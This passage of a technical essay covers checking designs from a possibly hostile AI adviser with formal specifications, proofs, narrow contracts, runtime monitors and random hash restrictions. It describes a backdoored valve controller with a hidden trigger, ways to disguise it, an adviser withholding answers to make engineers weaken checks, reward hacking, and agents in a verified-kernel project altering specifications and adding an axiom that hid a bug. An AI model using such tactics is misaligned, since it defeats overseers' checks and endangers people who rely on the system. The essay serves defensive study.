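This is the same formula with different letters. Equivalently, once five readings have come in, the valve may be shut only if at least one of the last five was 12 bar or lower. Technicians can still lower the stored limit for a vessel that runs at reduced pressure, and the opening rule then applies at the lower limit.

The formula has no symbol for "nothing else." Those words take effect only when the proof tool checks every possible sequence of messages at the port, so the engineers must include the port in their model of the controller and leave its messages unrestricted.

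The proof language can also introduce errors. In the widely used language Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero. Suppose engineers write the sensor rule as A − B > 50, in hundredths of a bar, and sensor A fails at a low reading. Then A − B is zero, and the rule never applies to the fault it was meant to catch. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of Lean specifications, found traps specific to Lean in 48 of 80 problems. In 21, the specification misstated the English description.

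### How a specification can pass a bad design

The simplest failure in a specification is to omit a requirement. In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because nothing requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input. They found a similar gap in the specification of a verified encryption library from Amazon Web Services. The library's code appeared correct, but a version that turned every message into a single zero byte would also have passed verification.

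AI-written specifications have such gaps too. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex had to specify pairs of numbers with no common factor. Its specification checked only that the two numbers were not both even, so it accepted 3 and 6. *Pre-QED* (2026) warns of a larger gap in verified software libraries. If a theorem covers only one sequence of calls to a library, the label "verified" may falsely reassure people who use the library in other ways.

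An assumption can also exclude the danger from the specification. Engineers might decide that the port rule applies only when no maintenance session is active, since technicians normally isolate the vessel first. An intruder could then open a session and hold the valve shut without violating the specification. Goldweber and colleagues found a wrong assumption in the specification of QBFT, a protocol that lets computers agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some of them are dishonest. The specification contained two mistakes that hid each other. It wrongly prevented dishonest computers from forwarding certain signatures they had received, and it let them use honest computers' signatures without ever receiving them. When the researchers removed the restriction on forwarding, the second mistake caused the safety proof to fail.

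A specification is vacuous if it holds without constraining the design as intended. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the term in verification to Beer and colleagues (2001), who studied formulas that pass because their "if" part is never true. Suppose the valve's sensor reports at most 16 bar, but someone enters the limit in kilopascals, as 1,200. No reading exceeds it, so every program satisfies the rule for opening the valve, including one that never opens it. Contradictory assumptions have the same effect, because anything follows from a contradiction. The simplest example, from *KaPilot* (2026), is a specification whose precondition is "false". It applies to no inputs, so any program meets it.

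### The fresh disk in the xv6 project

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe using AI agents at MIT to write a machine-checked proof about xv6, a small operating system for teaching. A small program has verified every step of such a proof. Part of the project concerned crash safety, which requires the file system to still work properly after a power failure.

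Near the end, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent whether all the parts were finished, expecting it to say yes. It replied that crash safety was not. The crash-safety theorem assumed that the computer started with a fresh copy of the original disk at every reboot, so a file system that ruined its disk in a crash could have satisfied it. The theorem was already listed as vacuous in a bullet point in the agent's project document, but they had not read the whole document because it was full of irrelevant details. In the published version, each restart begins with the disk as the power failure left it.

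The agent had not hidden the problem, and a direct question was enough to reveal it. But the proof checker did not flag it, because the theorem did follow from its assumptions. An adviser that wanted to hide such an assumption could have left out the bullet point.

The agents also often changed a function's specification to make the proof easier, or redefined the specification's terms until it guaranteed little or nothing. This happened early in the project, when each file contained both the specification and the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich attributed the changes to confusion about the rules. They moved specifications, code and proofs into separate files, which made it clear to the agents what they should not change.

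Mistakes in the specification of a single function were less serious, because the final theorem depended on all the functions fitting together, and its proof failed if two specifications conflicted. No similar check existed for the final theorem, so people had to judge whether it meant what they wanted.

Training can reward a model for exploiting bad specifications. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that earned rewards when its programs met their specifications. In a task about the area of a farm, the specification contained a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model called that function instead of writing the calculation itself.

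### Whether people can read formal specifications

Somebody has to compare the formula with what the engineers want, and experiments suggest that people do this badly. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested 62 adults recruited from the general public and from formal methods research groups. The specifications used signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can state exact times and quantities, to restrict how a team could move in a game of capture the flag on a grid. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it. Each participant judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers.

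Participants got 45% of their answers right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, when they needed to consider every plan.

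Neither translating the symbols into English nor presenting the specification as a decision tree made a significant difference to the scores. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

The game was new to all the participants and a mistake cost them less than a dollar, so the 45% figure is a poor guide to how a trained engineer would do with a week to study four rules. The bias towards approval is more worrying because Siu and colleagues also found signs of it when they reanalysed data from *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), which tested students on a logic course and 29 researchers with experience of LTL. Greenman and colleagues found that people made the most errors when they turned English into formulas, as engineers do when they write a specification. The idea for their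 study came from a talk in which the speaker explained LTL incorrectly and neither he nor the audience noticed.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested whether 86 Python programmers could tell if postconditions written by AI models were correct. A postcondition is a statement that should be true when a function finishes. The programmers judged 74% of the correct postconditions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain English explanations did not help overall. Poor explanations led to worse judgments than good ones, and made the programmers more confident than they were with no explanation.

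An "incorrect" postcondition in this experiment was one that rejected some correct answer. Engineers would probably discover such a mistake when a good design failed the check. For the valve, a condition that accepts incorrect behavior is more dangerous. The programmers also rated how completely each postcondition described its function, and these ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with a measure of how many bugs the postcondition could detect.

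AI reviewers may help screen specifications for errors, but in *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026), language models given this task were right on 64% of 405 questions and raised too many false alarms.

Engineers could also judge examples and let a tool write the formula. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a system that builds an LTL formula from a person's answers about example sequences. For the valve, it might show four high readings, one low reading and four more high readings, and ask whether the valve may stay shut throughout. An engineer can answer that without knowing formal logic. The system has not yet been tested with human users.

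### Testing the specification

Engineers can test a specification by giving the proof tool designs whose correct verdict they already know. It should reject every deliberately broken design and accept every good one. For the valve, the results would be as follows:

| Program | Opening rule alone | All four rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program | Accepts | Accept |
| Opens at the sixth high reading | Rejects | Reject |
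| Stays shut when the 24-bit trigger appears | Rejects | Reject |
| Lets the port raise the limit to 500 bar | Accepts | Reject (port rule) |
| Ignores the second sensor | Accepts | Reject (sensor rule) |
| Keeps the valve open all the time | Accepts | Reject (stay-shut rule) |

Checking good designs against the specification exposes rules that are too strict or that contradict each other. Suppose an early draft of the stay-shut rule allowed the valve to open only after five high readings. If the sensors disagreed at normal pressure, the sensor rule would require the valve to open and the draft would forbid it. No program could satisfy both, so the tool would reject even the correct one. A second good program that works differently, such as one that stores the last five readings instead of counting, can show whether the specification fits only one way of writing the code.

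Software can generate many of the broken designs. *MutDafny* (2025) makes small changes to programs written in the verification language Dafny. If a changed program still passes verification, the specification may be too weak. Goldweber and colleagues change the specification instead. If the existing program also meets a stricter version, the original specification allows something the program never does, and a person decides whether the specification should allow this. They combined this method with hand-written test cases and an automatic search for outputs that the specification leaves unconstrained, and found ten errors in the specifications of six real verified systems.

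Engineers can check separately for a vacuous rule by asking the tool for one run in which five consecutive readings exceed the limit. If no such run exists, as with the limit of 1,200, the opening rule constrains nothing. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a related test for theorems, which replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still works, the assumptions probably contradict each other. The test was added after a case involving the Fresnel integrals, which are functions used in optics. A translation of the formal statement back into English had looked faithful, but the statement's assumptions were contradictory.

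Two engineers can also write the specification separately from the same written description. A tool then searches for a sequence of events that one version allows and the other forbids. If one engineer uses the stored limit in the port rule and the other uses 12 bar, the tool might return a sequence in which someone raises the limit, the pressure reaches 15 bar and the valve stays shut. The engineers can see immediately which version is wrong.

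This works only if the second version is not derived from the first. *AuXSpec* (2026) proved that formal specifications agreed with executable versions of them. Nine of the 14 specification errors in the test set survived such a proof because the executable version repeated the mistake. A reviewer found them later by comparing each part of all 300 problems with its description. The reviewer could record an error only with a test case that exposed it. The same rule would suit a review of the valve's specification.

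The specification should not come from the design either. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave language models faulty programs along with their requirements. When a model's specification wrongly accepted the faulty program, it was usually because the program had misled the model, and less often because the specification was merely too weak. Agents4PLC made a similar mistake in the simulated factory, where the program and the properties for checking it contained the same misreading. If engineers finish the valve's rules before they see the adviser's program, a comment in it that calls the 24-bit comparison a check for a disconnected sensor cannot influence them.

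Reviewers need testing as well. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a planned reading study in which one specification contains a deliberately wrong clause, to catch people who answer from memory. A company could put a wrong clause in the valve's specification before a review and remove it afterwards. Reviewers who miss it have probably missed other errors too.

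Goldweber and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that a specification matches what its writers want. The broken designs test only for flaws that someone has thought of. Engineers can cover more flaws by building at least one broken design for every hazard in the hazard analysis, but a hazard missing from that analysis will have neither a rule nor a test.

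## Asking for designs in a form that leaves little room for hidden choices

Many programs can meet the same specification, and a dishonest adviser can choose among them. Engineers can narrow that choice by specifying the design's form as well as its behaviour. For example, they can limit what information each part receives and how much control it has over the plant.

### Small parts with narrow inputs

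The backdoored valve program can recognise its trigger because it receives the full 24-bit sensor reading. Suppose the engineers write the comparison with the limit themselves and ask the adviser only for the counting logic. This logic receives one bit per cycle, showing whether the reading was above the limit, and the adviser must write it as a table. For each count from zero to five and each value of the bit, the table lists the next count and the command to the valve. The table has only 12 rows, so an engineer can read all of it, and the trigger's 24-bit pattern cannot reach it.

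Each of the two parts needs an assume-guarantee contract, which lists what the part may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. The comparison guarantees that the bit is 1 exactly when the reading exceeds the limit. The table assumes this and guarantees an open command on the fifth high reading in a row. Engineers check each part against its own contract, then check that the contracts fit together. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends contracts for systems with AI components, because engineers generally cannot model and verify such a system as a whole. The paper's contracts also fix the units, which helps prevent mistakes like entering a limit in kilopascals where the program expects bar.

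*Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2012) proposes that every system has a minimum complexity that no technique can reduce. Splitting a design doesn't remove this complexity, but it lets engineers choose where to put it. For example, Canadian nuclear regulation requires a power station's safety systems to be completely separate from its ordinary control systems, which keeps the safety systems simpler.

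Smaller tasks are easier to check, but the adviser does not necessarily do them more safely. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents three separate tasks for each of 150 real vulnerabilities: filling in a function, rewriting a file and rebuilding a larger part of the project. GPT-5.6-Sol's code worked and avoided the vulnerability in 20% of the function tasks and 31% of the largest ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a gap leads an agent to reproduce the original flaw. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) also found that agents wrote less secure code when the existing code was insecure. Engineers who ask for a small part should therefore supply its contract and leave out old code they do not trust.

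### A restricted coding style

Some styles of code are much harder to analyse than others. Holzmann (2006), in *The Power of 10*, gives ten rules, written at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for safety-critical code, mainly in the language C. Functions may not call themselves, directly or through other functions, and should have no more than about 60 lines. The rules also forbid function pointers, which let a program decide while running which function to call next. Holzmann restricts the preprocessor, which rewrites C code before compilation, because it is "a powerful obfuscation tool". With ten preprocessor switches that each include or exclude a piece of code, one file can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different programs, and testers would have to test each one.

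Every loop must also have a fixed upper limit on its repetitions, and if a tool cannot prove the limit, the program breaks the rule even if it is harmless. Endless loops and nonlinear arithmetic in the malicious PLC programs exhausted the solver that Dantas and colleagues used. A tool applying Holzmann's rule could reject those programs without working out the arithmetic. Holzmann admits that developers were reluctant at first to work under such strict limits. An AI adviser can rewrite a rejected program with little effort, so engineers can be stricter with it.

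The valve's backdoor breaks none of the ten rules, since it needs only one comparison, but a reviewer is more likely to notice it in a short function with simple control flow. The engineers could add a rule that every number in the program must appear in the specification, which would expose the 24-bit pattern unless the adviser computed it from permitted numbers.

### A monitor that can override the design

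Some useful designs are too complicated for any of these methods. Suppose the adviser designs a burner controller that uses a trained neural network to save fuel. The engineers may be able to use the controller without verifying it, as long as a simpler device can always keep the vessel from bursting.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. A fast program that nobody can verify sorts a list, while a small verified wrapper lets it rearrange the items but not add, remove or change any. The wrapper then checks that the result is in order, which takes one pass through the list. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program does the sorting, so the final list is correct regardless of who wrote the fast program.

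Sha's Simplex architecture checks whether a simple backup controller could still recover after a command to a physical machine, because a monitor often cannot tell whether the command is the right one. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes how the monitor works out what could happen if the complex controller ran for one more cycle and the backup then took over for good. If any possible result is unsafe, the backup takes over immediately.

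For the pressure vessel, the relief valve and its controller can act as the monitor and backup. Suppose the burner can raise the pressure by at most 2 bar per second, and the valve takes half a second to open after the command. If the pressure passes 12 bar, the controller needs up to 50 milliseconds to collect five high readings. The pressure can therefore reach about

12 + 2 × (0.05 + 0.5) = 13.1 bar

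before the valve is open. If the vessel can withstand 15 bar and the open valve releases steam faster than the burner can produce it, no burner program can burst the vessel. The engineers have to check those physical figures, but they do not have to find every trigger in the burner program.

According to Sha, the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup controller performs a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. Larger systems may need several monitors. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) combines monitors with contracts between the parts, because a single monitor around the whole system makes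 the design harder to verify.

The monitor must keep working even if the other program is malicious. If the burner and valve programs shared a processor, a backdoor in the burner program could overwrite the valve program's memory or use up its computing time. *S3A* (2012) considers a complex controller infected with malware and puts the backup and the switching logic on a separate chip. The burner program must also be unable to change the pressure readings that the valve controller receives.

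A monitor protects only against the harm it was built to prevent. The relief valve will not stop the burner from producing carbon monoxide, and a backdoor could wear out the valve by making it open thousands of times. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) points out that a monitor should be simple enough to verify, step in whenever there is danger, and step in only when there is danger. A pressure limit can meet all three requirements fairly well. In a self-driving car, a simple monitor may mistake snowflakes for obstacles, while one that can tell the difference may be too complex to verify.

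### Asking for evidence with the design

Jackson and colleagues address the snow problem by making the complex controller supply evidence for its decisions. The car's laser scanner measures the distance to many points ahead. The controller removes the points it classifies as snow and sends the rest to the monitor as a certificate. The monitor checks that the remaining points are beyond the stopping distance and close enough together that no obstacle above a certain width and height could fit between them. In the proposed architecture, the scanner signs its readings so that the controller cannot add false ones.

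The monitor that Jackson and colleagues verified has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries. An earlier version, which they tested on a model car, had to sort the points. They then changed the format so that the controller had to deliver the points in order, which removed the sorting code from the trusted base and made verification nearly trivial. The certificate still cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and a tall but very thin obstacle can fit between the points.

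Engineers can also ask for a proof that covers a whole design and that a small program can check. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code, an AI programming agent, developed such a proof for one stage of a compiler, with high-level guidance from people.

Requiring a proof can also mean rejecting good designs. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (October 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92% of the problems in VeriContest, a benchmark from May 2026, but found proofs for only 14% when given correct code. Engineers who required proofs from that model would have rejected most of its correct programs. The paper is about solving the benchmark, so the share of correct programs rejected this way is probably falling.

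### Restricting the choice at random

For a large program, an enormous number of versions may still pass every check. In *How to safely use an optimizer* (2024), a post on LessWrong, Simon Fischer proposes ruling out most of them by also requiring the design to meet a condition that the engineers choose at random. If dangerous designs are rare enough, probably none will meet it.

The condition uses a hash function, which assigns every possible design a whole number from 0 to m − 1. The engineers pick the function at random from a strongly universal family, meaning that each design is equally likely to get any of the m numbers and the numbers of any two designs are independent. The adviser receives the function with the specification and must return an acceptable design whose number is zero. The engineers can compute the number themselves to check that it is zero.

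Let S be the number of acceptable designs, meaning those that pass the engineers' other checks, and let D be the number of dangerous ones among them. Each dangerous design has a 1/m chance of getting zero. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

probability that a dangerous design survives ≤ D/m

The engineers also want at least one acceptable design to survive. Let X be the number that do. Its average is S/m. Each design adds (1/m)(1 − 1/m) to the variance of X, and because any two designs are independent, these contributions simply add up. The variance is therefore less than S/m. Chebyshev's inequality states that a quantity is at least a distance t from its average with probability at most its variance divided by t². If no design survives, X is zero, which is S/m below its average. Setting t = S/m gives

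probability that no acceptable design survives < (S/m) ÷ (S/m)² = m/S

Suppose there are 10¹⁵ acceptable designs, of which 10⁶ are dangerous, and the engineers set m to 10¹⁰. The chance that any dangerous design survives is at most 1 in 10,000, and the chance that no acceptable design survives is below 1 in 100,000. On average, about 100,000 acceptable designs survive. The adviser can choose any of them, but probably none is dangerous, in which case it cannot return a dangerous design, however intelligent it is.

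A larger m lowers the first risk and raises the second. With these figures, the two limits are equal when m is the square root of D × S, or roughly 3.2 × 10¹⁰, and each is then about 1 in 32,000. If m is close to S, only about one design remains, and the adviser in effect returns a random acceptable design. Fischer compares this to a quantilizer, a system that picks at random from the best options instead of taking the single best one.

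The restriction also makes the adviser's job harder. Without a shortcut, it would have to try about ten billion acceptable designs to find one that maps to zero. The search would take less than three hours at a million valve programs per second, but over a million years of computing time if each design needs an hour of simulation. Fischer suggests that a smaller m might be enough for an adviser of limited ability, if the restriction makes dangerous designs harder to find by at least as much as acceptable ones. He regards the method as a last resort and would prefer that nobody build a powerful, untrustworthy adviser.

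### How many designs are dangerous

Nobody knows D. If D were 10¹² in the example, about 100 dangerous designs would survive and the adviser could return one of them. Fischer argues that D must be far smaller than S, because a design that secretly serves the adviser's purpose has to be highly optimised, and such designs are rare. He suggests estimating S from similar problems with known solutions. He expects a wide range of values of m to work, but says it is not clear how to choose one.

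If the engineers relied only on a test suite for the relief valve, dangerous designs would be common among those that passed. With a suite of a few thousand sensor readings, every correct program has millions of backdoored versions that also pass, because almost any 24-bit pattern could be the trigger. An attacker who can send false sensor data to the controller could use any of these versions.

One commenter on Fischer's post worried about backdoors that combine a compiler bug with a timing fault in the chip. Fischer replied that these should be very rare among valid implementations. That is plausible for a backdoor that needs several faults to occur together, but less so for a simple trigger, which takes only one comparison. The engineers would first need a check that rules out simple triggers, such as a proof covering every input. The random restriction would then apply to any dangers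 that remain.

The adviser can also create new versions of a design by changing text that has no effect, such as comments. There are about 209 billion possible comments of eight lowercase letters. Adding one to each of a million dangerous programs gives about 2 × 10¹⁷ dangerous texts, of which about 20 million will map to zero when m is 10¹⁰. The comments multiply S too, so a larger m would restore the protection, but engineers who counted only programs with different behaviour would set m far too low. They can avoid this by removing comments and standardising names and layout before computing the hash, and a strict coding style leaves them less to standardise.

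### When the adviser refuses

An adviser may report that it cannot find a design. With the figures above, the chance that none exists is less than 1 in 100,000, so either the adviser lacks the ability, the engineers overestimated S, or the adviser is withholding an answer. The engineers will be tempted to make the task easier by lowering m. If they lower it to 10,000, about 100 dangerous designs will survive on average, so a hostile adviser has a reason to withhold an answer until they lower m.

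Fischer warns that lowering m could be very dangerous for this reason. He suggests putting the same request to several advisers, and discarding or retraining any that fails to find an answer others can find. He also points out that this would not work if all sufficiently capable advisers withheld answers to the same questions. A safer policy is to fix m in advance and give up on the request if the adviser refuses. Drawing a new hash function with the same m is less risky than lowering m, but 100 draws still raise the upper limit on the chance of a dangerous survivor from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

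### Gwern's objection

In the comments on the post, Gwern Branwen objected that Fischer was worrying about the wrong designs. Most insecure systems are insecure because somebody left out a protection, and there are far more ways to leave one out than to include them all. In Gwern's example, an AI with no hidden purpose produces a plan for curing cancer, and people check it dozens of times without finding anything suspicious. But the plan doesn't set unique passwords for its databases, a step unrelated to curing cancer. Strangers copy the AI from the backups, remove its safety training and share it online.

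A random restriction does not help with this, because it leaves the proportion of unsafe designs about the same. If a tenth of the 10¹⁵ acceptable designs lack a protection, about 10,000 of the 100,000 designs that remain will lack it too. An adviser that chooses without regard to safety will return an unsafe design about one time in ten, while a hostile adviser can return one every time.

The results from Wu and colleagues suggest that a tenth may be optimistic. Their requests never mentioned security, and hidden tests checked for the known vulnerability. Claude Fable 5 produced working code for 91% of the tasks, but only 28% of that code was secure. The agents did best on memory errors, which careful programming tends to prevent anyway. They almost never withheld sensitive information when nobody had told them to. All the tasks came from places where real projects had been vulnerable, so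 the failure rate in ordinary code is probably lower.

Fischer agreed that omissions matter but said that removing a superintelligent adversary would still be extremely useful. He argued that defending against people and accidents, as ordinary security does, should be much easier. In the cancer example, he said, people could run the plan on a separate computer and keep the AI's own computer off the internet. Gwern answered that people had connected language models to the internet anyway, and that human incentives are a powerful adversary. Fischer accepted this and said his method did not solve the problem of getting people to be careful.

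Gwern also argued that when unsafe designs are common, even a single yes-or-no choice gives a hostile adviser a lot of influence. For example, it could pick the database software whose users most often forget to set a password. Another commenter objected that an adviser left with two surviving designs cannot choose which detail differs between them, and Fischer agreed. Even so, if a tenth of acceptable designs are unsafe, the chance that at least one of the two is unsafe is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, so a hostile adviser could nearly double the risk by choosing between them.

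Fischer's method is useful against rare flaws that an adviser would have to seek out, provided the engineers choose m well. For common omissions, asking for the missing protection helps more. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, the share of tasks for which GPT-5.6-Sol wrote working, secure code rose from 25% to 46%. Of the three other models they tried this with, two gained 16 to 17 percentage points and the third gained one point. A specific rule is better still, because a tool can enforce it. With the sensor rule in the valve's specification, the proof tool rejects every program that ignores the second sensor. Without the rule, those programs would survive the random restriction as often as any others.

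## Proving that a design meets its specification

Once engineers have written rules for the relief valve, a proof tool can show that a program obeys them on every possible input. These tools differ in how large a design they can handle and how much of the proof a person or an AI has to supply.

### How proof tools cover every input

A model checker checks each state that a design can reach against the rules. If a rule fails, it returns the sequence of inputs that led to the failure. The valve program has about 100 million combinations of stored count and sensor data, which is manageable. But each extra bit of memory doubles that number, so a program with 40 more bits could have about a trillion times as many states.

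An automated solver works with formulas instead of individual states. A tool turns the program and the rule into a formula that describes a violation, and the solver searches for values that make the formula true. Suppose a violation would require a reading that is above 12 bar but fails the program's own test for being above 12 bar. These conditions contradict each other, so the solver can rule out the violation without trying any readings. Solvers need little help from people, but some formulas are too hard for them to solve, such as those from the malicious PLC programs that repeatedly squared a number.

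In interactive proof, a person or an AI writes the proof in a language such as Lean or Rocq, and a small program checks every step. This method takes the most work, but it can handle designs that the automatic tools cannot, including those with no fixed limit on the size of their data.

### An invariant for the relief valve

Let r be the number of consecutive high readings, ending with the present one. The program does not store r, but the proof uses it to describe the readings so far. Let c be the stored count, which stops at five. The program opens the valve exactly when c is five, and the opening rule requires the valve to be open whenever r is at least five.

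The rule cannot be proved directly, by showing that it holds at the start and that every cycle preserves it, because a cycle can turn a state that satisfies the rule into one that breaks it. Suppose r is 4 and c is 0. The valve is shut, which the rule allows. After one more high reading, r is 5 but c is only 1, so the valve stays shut, which breaks the rule. The program can never reach the state where r is 4 and c is 0, but the rule alone does not exclude it.

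The proof needs a stronger statement that links the counter to the readings. Engineers call a statement that holds in every state the program can reach an invariant. This one is enough:

c = min(r, 5), and the valve is shut exactly when c < 5

The proof then has four parts:

- At the start, r and c are both zero and the valve is shut, so the invariant holds.
- A low reading sets r and c to zero and shuts the valve, so the invariant still holds.
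- A high reading raises r to r + 1 and sets c to min(c + 1, 5). Because c was min(r, 5), its new value is min(r + 1, 5). The program opens the valve exactly when that value is five, so the invariant still holds.
- If r is at least five, the invariant makes c equal to five, so the valve is open, as the opening rule requires.

The second and third parts are the inductive step. Together with the first, they cover every sequence of readings, however long.

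Now suppose the design contains the backdoor, and its 24-bit trigger, T, represents a pressure above the limit. (If T represented a lower pressure, the opening rule would allow the valve to stay shut on that cycle anyway.) If r and c are both 4 and the next reading is T, both rise to 5, but the hidden condition keeps the valve shut. This violates both the invariant and the opening rule.

How rarely T occurs makes no difference to the proof, because the inductive step must hold for every reading and one exception breaks it. The formula for a violation includes the program's own comparison with T, so the solver can take the trigger value from there instead of guessing it. It could find a 64-bit trigger almost as easily, although trying every 64-bit value would take far too long.

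An attacker could disguise the comparison. For example, the program could put each reading through a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles it and is very hard to reverse, and compare the result with a constant. The solver might then run out of time before finding the trigger. In that case it would also fail to prove that no trigger exists, so engineers who require a proof would reject the program without learning what was wrong.

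The adviser might instead offer a weaker invariant, in which the valve is shut exactly when c < 5 or the latest reading is T. The backdoored program satisfies this invariant at the start and preserves it on every cycle. But the fourth part of the proof fails because the opening rule does not follow from this invariant, which allows the valve to be shut after five high readings if the fifth is T.

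### Letting an AI write the proof

Invariants and proofs are hard for people to find but easy for a machine to check. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) argues that this makes the task well suited to language models, because they can propose many candidates and a checker that contains no AI can reject the bad ones, whether they are mistakes or deliberate tricks. Nobody has to trust the model. The paper adds that people must review specifications more carefully than ever, since the checker cannot determine whether a specification is right.

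AI systems can now write many such proofs. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, had agents write a program, a specification and a proof for each of the 164 small Python tasks in the HumanEval benchmark. All 164 eventually passed a final audit by an AI, two of them after targeted repairs. Experts had studied the agents' failures on these same tasks and turned the lessons into written procedures for the agents, so the result does not show how well agents would do on new tasks.

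AI agents have more difficulty specifying and verifying programs in unfamiliar languages. Zhai and colleagues also gave agents 31 programs in a language whose symbols had changed meaning, so that a minus sign might mean addition. With one attempt per program, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna produced an acceptable specification and proof for 15 to 19, depending on the guidance it received. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash managed 16 to 18 on a small budget. When the symbols kept their usual meanings, Luna solved all 31 within four attempts. Newer models would probably do better, but engineers whose controllers use an unusual programming language can't count on the success rates that AI reaches in Python.

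The same researchers built 12 defective packages of programs and proofs, and every proof passed its checker. In one package, an added rule skipped faulty code and asserted, without proof, the result the specification required. AI auditors found all 12 defects and accepted 12 clean packages. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as about 76%. The researchers also had not designed the defects to fool these auditors.

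Companies have begun to apply these methods to software in use. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes translating production cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, where two commercial AI systems prove it correct. The proofs are about the Lean translation, so they apply to the original code only if the translator works correctly.

### The xv6 project

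xv6, the teaching operating system that Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified with AI agents, is much larger than a valve controller. Its kernel, the central part that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, has 6,657 lines of code, which become 8,725 machine instructions. The kernel runs on several processors at once and can be interrupted at almost any moment, so the proof has to cover an enormous number of possible orders of events.

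The development contains about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or 240 for every line of the kernel. Tools generated about 330,000 of those lines and agents wrote the rest. The project took 102 days, including the time to build the proof framework.

One of the final theorems is that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. For that to be true, the kernel must start correctly, load the right programs from the disk and switch between them without mixing up their memory. The theorem also covers files, combinations of several commands, and power failures. Users can run unverified programs in a restricted mode, and the proof shows that these programs cannot corrupt the kernel, whatever instructions they contain.

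The proof is about the bytes that the computer runs, not the source code, so it would have failed if a faulty or malicious compiler had inserted a backdoor that made the theorem false.

### The bugs that the proof exposed

Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 13 bugs, including ten in the kernel and one in grep, a program that searches text. In one case, a processor could still run leftover instructions from an old program after xv6 loaded a new one. In another, a request to stop process number zero marked an empty slot in the process table, so a later process that used the slot was stopped as soon as it started.

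The proof exposed one kernel bug that testing had missed. The kernel needed a certain memory feature but never switched it on. The developers had tested xv6 only on QEMU, a program that imitates a computer, where the feature is on by default. The proof used the official specification for RISC-V, the type of processor that xv6 runs on, where the feature is off by default.

Another bug was in the Sail model, the formal description of RISC-V processors that Kaashoek and Zeldovich used. The model allowed one processor to restore a memory mapping that another had just deleted, and its developers agreed that this was an error. The last of the 13 bugs was in a tool that translates the model into Lean. Where the model contains "A and B", a processor should skip B if A is false, but the translated version still carried out B.

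### What the xv6 theorem does not cover

The theorem restricts what the system may print but does not require it to print anything, so a kernel that froze immediately would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 to confirm that it does produce output, but they have not proved that every process keeps making progress. This gap would be serious for a relief valve, which would never open if its program shared a processor with other programs and never got to run.

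They also have not proved non-interference, the property that one process cannot learn another's data. Researchers have proved it for another kernel, seL4, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026).

### How much of the work people did

Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts containing 160,091 words. Half of the prompts had 13 words or fewer, and a typical one told an agent to finish the proof of a particular function. The agents produced 489,448 messages and ran for 2,153 hours. These totals are slight underestimates because about 9% of the sessions are missing from the records. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the project also rented several large computers.

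The longer prompts contained most of the design decisions. The agents were good at proving a clearly stated result but poor at choosing concepts. For the file system, they described everything in terms of raw disk blocks until the researchers made them define files and directories. Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof, and the researchers had to discard its work and state the goal more precisely. Kaashoek also helped develop xv6, so an engineering company without such experts should expect to take longer.

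One agent could not prove that a function for allocating file records was correct, so it changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. The axiom hid a bug that the agent had not noticed. A dishonest adviser could hide a bug this way deliberately, so engineers should have the proof tool list every axiom that the final theorem depends on. For xv6, the list contains one standard axiom of logic and two that the hardware model needs.

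### The trusted base

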